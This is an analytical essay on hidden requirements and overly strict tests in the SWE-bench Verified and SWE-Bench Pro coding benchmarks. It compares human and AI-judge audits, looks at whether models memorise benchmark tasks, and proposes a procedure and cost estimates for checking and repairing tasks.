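Even the top of that range, 50 tasks, is well below the 82 that OpenAI later flagged. Chance could explain part of the gap. If the 40 tasks were a random sample, finding 14 invalid ones is consistent with a true rate of about 22% to 50%. The calculation also assumes that every task solved by at least three of the five submissions was valid.

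Leniency is a less convincing explanation. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately very strict. They rejected one task because its issue text mentions a failure with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu would normally accept such a test, because they expect a correct fix to handle closely related inputs.

Brand and Denain gave two reasons for trusting the benchmark. The projects' maintainers had merged every PR, and, more importantly in their view, the tasks had passed the 2024 screening. But a maintainer who merges a PR is approving a fix for the project, and has no reason to ask whether an outsider who had read only the issue could pass the PR's tests. Neither reason was independent evidence that the screening had caught hidden requirements. Brand and Denain did have independent evidence about the tasks' quality from their own reading of 40 of them,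 in which they found a substantial number of flaws.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, although the page still gives the old estimate of 5% to 10%.

### One missing value in 500 tasks

Wang and colleagues examined much more material than the solver gets, including discussions, code reviews and later PRs. A second researcher reviewed the categories, and a third helped settle disagreements. Some of the mismatches they found have little to do with hidden requirements:

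| Mismatch | Tasks | Can it create a hidden requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| The PR does more than the issue asks | 22 | Yes, if the tests cover the extra work |
| The PR introduces a bug or leaves the fix incomplete | 30 | Only if the tests enforce the faulty behaviour |
| People added to or changed the request in later discussion | 18 | Yes, if the tests follow the later version |
| The PR repairs or completes an earlier PR | 3 | Not by itself |
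| The tests require an exact value missing from the issue | 1 | Yes |

The rows add up to more than 68 because some tasks have several mismatches. Some mismatches are defects in the reference solution, which do not mean that the tests reject other correct solutions. In sympy-13852, for example, the PR fixed the reported problem but caused random test failures that needed another fix. Excluding tasks whose only problem is a defective or follow-up PR leaves 35 to 41 tasks, or about 7% to 8% of the benchmark.

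The 22 PRs that do too much are close in number to the 26 wide tests in OpenAI's audit, although the two groups may not contain the same tasks. The reviews differ far more on narrow tests. OpenAI counted 49, while the nearest category in *PAIChecker* contains a single task, astropy-13033. The issue in that task describes an exception that should tell the user which required columns are missing, but the test passes only if the message matches one exact sentence.

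Definitions explain some of this difference. The category covers exact values such as error messages, so a test that imports an unstated function name, as in pylint-4551, does not clearly fit. Wang and colleagues also counted an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for the missing information. This rule is more objective than judging whether an issue seems vague, but a maintainer who knows the project may not notice that information an outsider would need is missing.

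But definitions don't explain the whole difference. The unstated value `"0-0-0"` in django-16667 fits the category, yet Wang and colleagues did not count it there. They may have missed it because their guiding principle was to compare the written descriptions first, since those are easier to compare, and then use the code to check the result. A PR description often mentions an extra feature, as it does for sympy-18199, but is much less likely to mention a single value in a test.

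Even researchers who read all 500 tasks to find mismatches recorded almost none of the narrow tests. This makes the 2024 annotators' mistakes less surprising, although OpenAI had told them to look for such tests.

### Two AI judges

Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both judges gave it at least a 3 on their four-point scale. Of the 117 flagged tasks, 78 got a final score of 3, meaning that the tests require one visible result, such as an exact message, when several would be valid. The other 39 got a 4, meaning that the tests depend on how someone wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function.

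To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 tasks for which they already had good evidence of whether the tests were fair, including 187 whose tests earlier human reviews had found too strict. They counted a test as known to be fair only if all three annotators had found no problem with it and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had passed it with a variety of patches.

They developed the prompt on 138 of these tasks and used the other 206 for a single final trial. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 strict tests (89%) and 4 of the 94 fair ones (4%). If similar error rates applied to all of SWE-bench Verified, the 117 flags would imply that about 113 tasks have overly strict tests.

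However, Aggarwal and Hu chose the trial tasks because the answers were clear, so they don't know how accurate the judges are on borderline cases. The judges also could not see the repository, so they may have flagged a detail that a developer could have learned from existing code, or missed a requirement that looks reasonable until someone reads that code.

### Running rejected patches against looser tests

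Aggarwal and Hu therefore checked the flags by running code. They took 2,186 patches from the 30 best public submissions, each of which had failed the tests that check a flagged task's fix but had broken nothing else. These patches covered 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen only the test requirements that the issue text did not specify. The new tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code, and they had to accept both the gold patch and patches that had passed before. The model produced valid tests for 93 tasks and left the tests for the other 15 unchanged, on the grounds that they matched the issue. With the looser tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 rejected patches (61%) passed.

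Some patches would pass looser tests even if the original tests had been fair. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and made the model loosen one requirement in each. The looser tests passed 120 of 417 previously rejected patches, or 29%. Most of the 120 came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had checked.

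The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tests had rejected working fixes. But some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong in ways the looser tests no longer detect.

The gap widened when Claude Opus 5.5 was free to leave the tests alone and did not see the judges' comments. It changed the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and none of the 79 unflagged ones. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges and may have repeated its earlier judgments.

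The task pylint-4661 gives an especially clear example of an unfair test. A user asked for Pylint to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow the XDG specification, a convention for where programs keep their files on Linux. According to the issue text, data belongs in `~/.local/share/`, in a folder named after the program, but the test requires Pylint to use the cache directory, normally `~/.cache/pylint`.

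The issue names one folder and the test expects another, so a solver who follows the issue fails. None of the top 30 submissions was credited with solving the task, but all 30 patches passed a loosened version of the test. The 2024 annotators all gave the original test a 0 or a 1, although they could have found the contradiction by comparing the two folders.

A patch can pass a loosened test and still be wrong. In the same task, the new test accepts almost any absolute path that names Pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge this limitation. They calculate that each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks if every newly accepted patch counted as a solution, but they treat those gains as upper limits.

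On 86 tasks, or 17% of the benchmark, at least one rejected patch passed the looser tests. OpenAI flagged a similar number, 82, by a very different method, though the two sets may overlap only partly. Together, these results make Epoch AI's upper estimate of 10% look too low.

### Scores above the 83.6% ceiling

Several models now score above 83.6%, the ceiling if nobody could pass any of the 82 tasks that OpenAI flagged. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026) lists scores from independent tests that all use the same simple scaffold. A model's total number of failures also gives the smallest number of the 82 tasks it must have passed:

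| Model | Score | Tasks failed | Flagged tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 121 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 25 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 19 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 18 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 15 | 67 |

Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum. The top score exceeds 95%, which SWE-bench's creators gave as their upper estimate of the highest achievable score.

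DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 45 tasks that annotators expected to take more than an hour, although the AI judges flagged more than half of them.

Most of the 82 tasks are therefore possible to pass. OpenAI had already seen signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If those 31 are all among the 82, GPT-5.2 passed 38% of the flagged tasks.

One could therefore object that some of the flagged tests were fair and the tasks were just hard. But a model can also pass an unfair test if it happens to make the same choice as the maintainers. High scores may or may not show that the tests are fair, depending on how the models found the details missing from the issue text.

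### Luck, inference or memory

Luck can explain only a small part of these results. If a model had an even chance of guessing each hidden detail, it would pass about 41 of the 82 tasks on average, and its chance of passing 67 or more would be far below one in a million. To pass 67, it would need to guess correctly about four times in five, which would mean the details were easy to guess and so hardly hidden.

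A more plausible explanation is that models infer many details from the code. Projects have conventions for naming arguments, choosing exception types and formatting values, and a careful solver can search for similar cases. Newer models are also better programmers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (2026). Some of the 82 tasks may have been very difficult for o3 but fair to a more capable solver.

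Solvers are less able to infer a missing detail when it is arbitrary. They cannot learn from the code that a new function should be named `get_annotation`, and the issue in pylint-4661 points to the wrong folder. A model that passes such a task may well have memorized the solution.

OpenAI found strong evidence that models remember parts of the benchmark. It had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task to see what they could recall. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue text and the exact change in the gold patch. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word. But OpenAI selected these as strong examples, so they don't show how often models remember the hidden details of unfair tasks.

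Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common such memories are. They gave models a task's ID and small pieces of its issue text, but no access to the code, and human experts checked the responses for information that was not in the prompt. Every model showed signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks. Each could supply specific content from the patch or tests for more than 18% of the tasks, or at least 90. The models may have guessed some of that content, especially where the fix was short.

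Chen and colleagues also disguised the repositories by rewording issues, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release. This suggests the disguise hurt performance mainly by removing familiar material. But the drop was measured across the whole benchmark, so it can't show how models passed the tasks with hidden requirements.

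*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled the benchmark's file paths up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. The gap suggests memorization, but the 53% rate suggests that models can often work out file paths without having seen the benchmark.

Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain Claude Mythos Preview's improvement on SWE-bench. It used a Claude model to compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised the solution. The checker looked for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other approaches were possible. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models had produced a suspicious patch.

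At its main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench editions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% and Opus 4.6 80.8% before the removal, a lead of 13.1 points, so most of the lead remained.

But the result doesn't rule out memory as the reason Mythos Preview passed unfair tests. A comparison of whole patches can easily miss a single remembered name or folder, which may be all a model needs to meet a hidden requirement. Anthropic also found that adding the suspicious tasks back lowered the older models' scores but left Mythos Preview's roughly unchanged. It says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) reports scores of 95% and 95.5% and refers readers to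 this earlier analysis for its memorisation check.

Newer models have had more opportunities to learn the answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the model's knowledge extends to May 2026, three months after OpenAI published `get_annotation` and `edit_only` as examples of hidden requirements. A model can also learn such details from a project's later code or documentation without seeing the benchmark.

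Some models might look up the answer during a test. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history of each repository to prevent this. Vals AI says it runs its tests in isolated cloud sandboxes but does not mention either precaution.

Aggarwal and Hu propose an experiment that could separate memory from inference. Researchers would ask models to supply the hidden details from the issue text alone, then again with access to the repository, and compare models released at different times. Memory would be the obvious explanation if a model could name `get_annotation` without seeing the code, but inference would be more likely if it had to read the code first.

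Without that experiment, nobody can say how many of the flagged tasks the models pass from memory. Memory is the best explanation where the required detail is arbitrary or contradicts the issue, but models probably infer the detail in many of the other tasks. A score of 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tests are fair. The failed patches are more informative, because the tests rejected at least some reasonable solutions, such as the patches that put Pylint's data where the issue asked.

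## How to check tests for hidden requirements

The 2024 annotators had to judge whether a reasonable solution could fail the tests, but OpenAI didn't ask them to write one. A reviewer who writes a correct solution and runs it can see whether the tests reject it. The following procedure leads up to that experiment:

1. List everything the tests demand.
2. Mark each demand as stated in the issue, settled by the existing code, or open.
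3. For each open demand, write a correct solution that breaks it.
4. Run that solution against the tests.
5. Compare it with models' failed attempts.
6. Repair the task or drop it, and check any repair.

The steps for listing, marking and searching for counterexamples follow the instructions Aggarwal and Hu gave their AI judges. The other steps draw on audits and repairs of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended when it gave up SWE-bench Verified. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure with human reviewers, but there is evidence for the individual steps.

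### Listing and marking the demands

Aggarwal and Hu's judges had to list every name the tests use, every value, order, type and message they check, every input, and every internal part they replace with a stand-in. This breaks the vague question of whether a test is fair into small comparisons. For pylint-4551, the list would have started with the two unstated function names.

A test requirement is settled if the issue or the existing code leaves only one reasonable choice. Reviewers need access to the repository to judge this. Without it, the Django test that expects an error message from `argparse` would look unfair.

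In *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, Slak reported the date-widget crash in django-16667 and showed that anyone could cause it by putting the year 1234567821345678 in a page's URL. Python raises an OverflowError because its date type cannot hold a number that large. Slak identified the line responsible and attached a patch, which may be why no one on the ticket discussed the return value.

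*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the tests and the existing code, which has a precedent for handling invalid dates. When Python raises a ValueError for an impossible date such as 30 February 2000, the widget returns the submitted numbers as `"2000-2-30"`. The gold patch adds a separate rule for OverflowError that always returns `"0-0-0"`.

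| What the tests demand | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The method `value_from_datadict` doesn't crash on a huge year | Stated | Slak names the method and the error |
| The method returns a string | Settled by the code | It already returns one for other impossible dates |
| The string is exactly `"0-0-0"` | Open | The precedent is to return the submitted numbers |
| A date field handles `"0-0-0"` correctly | Settled by the code | The test bypasses the widget, so a fix to the widget cannot affect it |

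The test submits a huge year with month 12 and day 1, and it requires the result `"0-0-0"`. The widget already writes 0 for a missing number, so a developer might treat the unusable year as missing too. Replacing only the year would give `"0-12-1"`, which also fails.

### Writing and running a counterexample

The simplest fix for django-16667 is to handle OverflowError the way the code already handles ValueError, which stops the crash but fails the test. With this fix, the widget returns `"9223372036854775808-12-1"` for the test's input. Django's date field cannot read this as a date, so it rejects the form, as it does for 30 February.

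A counterexample counts only if a competent developer could plausibly have written it from the issue. It should also pass all the existing tests, so that it fails only because of the requirement the issue leaves open.

Reading the counterexample is not enough to establish this. Gerek and colleagues had an AI judge score patches without running them, and it gave one patch for the task astropy-8707 a score of 0.943 out of 1. The patch contained a stray piece of a function definition, and Python couldn't load the file.

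Reviewers can often save time by editing the gold patch instead of starting from scratch. For pylint-4551, they only need to rename `get_annotation` wherever the code uses it. For sympy-18199, they can write the short check that returns the missing zero and leave out support for composite moduli.

### Comparing failed attempts

Gerek and colleagues examined patches for django-16667 from 15 AI systems. Thirteen extended the existing rule to OverflowError, and none of the 15 passed. In 2024, a label of 1 was meant for tests that reject only unusual solutions, but this test rejects the most common one. The 13 patches show that the counterexample isn't contrived, although they aren't fully independent because some of the systems use related models.

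Gerek and colleagues also had an AI agent study the old code and write a checklist for a correct fix. The agent had the gold patch's length but not its contents. Two of the checklist's nine criteria required the widget to return its usual string for huge numbers. One of the rejected patches therefore scored 1, while the gold patch scored 0.773. This supports marking `"0-0-0"` as open, although the checklist repeated the test's mistake by requiring one of several valid choices.

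Reviewers should look at failed attempts, but only after forming their own judgement, so that a model's mistake doesn't steer them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) searched the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro for flaws in two ways. In one audit, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, and a person reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the other, an AI judge read the failed runs of four agent setups and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed.

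One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to fall back on the name of the application's folder, so two agent setups reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`.

Failed attempts can't replace reading, however. The second audit did not flag 146 of the tasks that the first one had.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro should have had fewer hidden requirements than SWE-bench Verified, because its instructions list the requirements and describe any new functions the tests use. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and audited it after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

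The audit, published in July, used several steps of the procedure above. An automated filter first analyzed each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, OpenAI used agents based on Codex, its coding agent, to run tests, read the surrounding code and look for common failures among the models' attempts. The agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. OpenAI gave the agents access to the code because the code often settles details that the instructions leave vague.

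In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI had trained them on the types of flaw and on difficult cases, and they had to support their labels with concrete evidence. OpenAI doesn't say whether the engineers wrote counterexamples.

The agent review marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

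The engineers marked 49 more tasks as broken than the agent review did, but this does not show that people are better at finding hidden requirements. The two reviews differed most on tests that are too weak, which engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. That difference of about 39 tasks could account for most of the gap.

The preselection also makes the engineers' accuracy hard to judge. The review included no unflagged tasks, so an engineer who called every task broken would have seemed the most thorough. But the engineers had to find the flaws themselves, because they saw the filter's analysis only afterwards.

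A smaller study, *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), gives a better idea of what reviewers miss. It describes a benchmark built from projects in 13 less commonly tested programming languages. To check the study's AI judges, two engineers independently reviewed 65 tasks from different stages of the work, each with a record of a model's attempt. They looked for tests that were too weak or too strict.

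The engineers marked 44 and 41 tasks as defective but disagreed on 25, giving a kappa of only 0.15. After discussing those 25, they judged 21 defective, usually because one engineer had spotted something the other had missed. This brought the total to 51 defective tasks, but both engineers had initially marked only 30 of them. On average, each engineer had missed about one in five of the defective tasks, even with a model's attempt to look at.

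Three AI judges reviewed the same tasks, and any one of them could reject a task. They caught 49 of the 51 defective tasks but also rejected 7 of the 14 sound ones. Judges like these can flag tasks for people to check, but relying on their verdicts alone would remove many sound tasks from the benchmark.

People do correct such mistakes. Engineers working with Dan and colleagues rejected the AI's complaints about 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. In most of those complaints, the AI had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

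### Repairing a task or dropping it

For django-16667, the choices look like this:

| Choice | What would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the test | Accept any result that makes the form reject the date | A careless version could accept wrong solutions |
| Add the missing detail | Tell the solver to return `"0-0-0"` for huge numbers | The solver has less to work out |
| Drop the task | Remove it from the benchmark | The benchmark loses a real bug that is easy to reproduce |

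A test that checked only that the code doesn't crash would be too loose. It would accept a fix that returns nothing, and an optional date field would then treat the bad date as if the user had left it blank. In Aggarwal and Hu's control experiment, loosened versions of apparently fair tests did let incomplete fixes through.

Zheng and colleagues repaired tasks on a larger scale in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026). According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team collected 119 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. In 75 tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring particular strings, types, orderings or behaviour at boundary values that the task did not specify.

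Starting from reported problems saves work but misses unreported ones. The team revised only 102 tasks, so it did not revise at least 147 of the 249 that OpenAI's engineers had marked as broken.

Zheng's team checked its repairs by having models attempt the revised tasks. But a model may pass because it already knows the missing detail or has looked it up. Dan and colleagues report that with access to published solutions blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. A pass is therefore weak evidence for a repair if the model could look up the answer. Even without access, the model may remember the answer.

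Dan and colleagues repaired the same benchmark under a stricter rule. They never changed a hidden test to fit the instructions, because they believed this would change what the benchmark measures. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions didn't mention, they added that behaviour to the instructions, but not how the gold patch implemented it. If a test depended on how the developers had written their code, Dan and colleagues dropped the task, because explaining the requirement would have given away the solution.

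A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. Dan and colleagues kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than judging whether the new text looks complete, because the engineer couldn't use the gold patch to fill gaps in the instructions.

They repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements and dropped another 22. Only 25 of the repairs fixed problems that the two audits had flagged and engineers had confirmed. The other 94 came from a final review of the whole benchmark. Either the audits had missed many hidden requirements, or the final review added details that a good solver could have inferred.

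The repairs made some tasks much easier to solve. In one task, Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove `.app` from the folder name. All five systems they tested then solved the task, which no earlier setup had done. The best system now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so the repaired benchmark can hardly distinguish the leading models.

Adding details also changes what a benchmark measures, because solvers no longer have to infer them. If users wouldn't care about a detail, as with `"0-0-0"`, loosening the test is better. If the detail is substantial behaviour, such as support for composite moduli in sympy-18199, the issue text should mention it or the tests should stop checking it. In pylint-4551, the tests call the new functions directly, so the easiest repair is to tell the solver their names and what they should return.

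Dobrovolskii and colleagues allowed repairs to both tests and task descriptions. After changing a test, they could regrade existing patches, but after changing a description, they needed new attempts from models given the new text. On the 63 tasks where they changed only the tests, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate rose from 29.1% to 67.2% when they regraded the same patches. Some of the newly accepted patches may still be wrong, although the team also tightened tests that were too weak.

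Dropping flawed tasks is simpler than repairing them, but it can leave a benchmark much smaller. An older pipeline, which discarded repairable tasks and also could not install as many tasks, would have kept only 68 of the 202 tasks in *Longtail-SWE*.

### What the reviews cost

Oliva and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks by hand costs about $100,000, compared with $5.10 for their automated system. Elsewhere they give an upper limit of $0.51 per task, or $510 for 1,000 tasks. Even at the higher price, the automated labels would cost about 1/200 as much as labelling by hand.

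| Review | Reported cost or time | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Three people label each task (Oliva and colleagues' estimate) | $100,000 for 1,000 tasks | $100 |
| Oliva and colleagues' automated system | $5.10 for 1,000 tasks, or up to $0.51 each | $0.01 to $0.51 |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges | $94 for 1,343 tasks | $0.07 |
| Gerek and colleagues' AI-written checklist | $0.25 for a typical task, plus half a cent per patch | $0.33 with 15 patches |
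| Engineers check flagged tasks (Dan and colleagues) | 404 hours for 200 tasks | $150 |

The last figure assumes $75 an hour, the rate implied by Oliva and colleagues' estimate for the 2024 screening. It may not include the time engineers spent writing solutions from the revised instructions. OpenAI has not published the cost of its audits.

Oliva and colleagues' system doesn't label tests accurately enough to replace human annotators. On 110 tasks, its test labels matched the majority of the 2024 annotators 68.5% of the time. When people checked its work on 48 tasks, they agreed with 60% of its test labels. It did much better on issue texts, where the corresponding figures were 87.3% and 93.5%. Aggarwal and Hu's judges, which used newer models, were far more accurate about tests, at least in clear cases.

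A sensible compromise is to have AI judges read every task and people check only those the judges flag. Running Aggarwal and Hu's judges on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would cost about $35. At least one judge flagged each of 204 tasks, and having people check these at two hours each would take about 410 hours and cost roughly $31,000. Checking all 500 would take 1,000 hours and cost $75,000.

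Reviewing only the flagged tasks saves time, but flaws that both judges miss go undetected. Reviewers could estimate how many there are by also checking 50 of the 296 unflagged tasks, chosen at random, which would take another 100 hours. If the reviewers didn't know which tasks the judges had flagged, the same sample would show how often people object to tasks the judges didn't flag.
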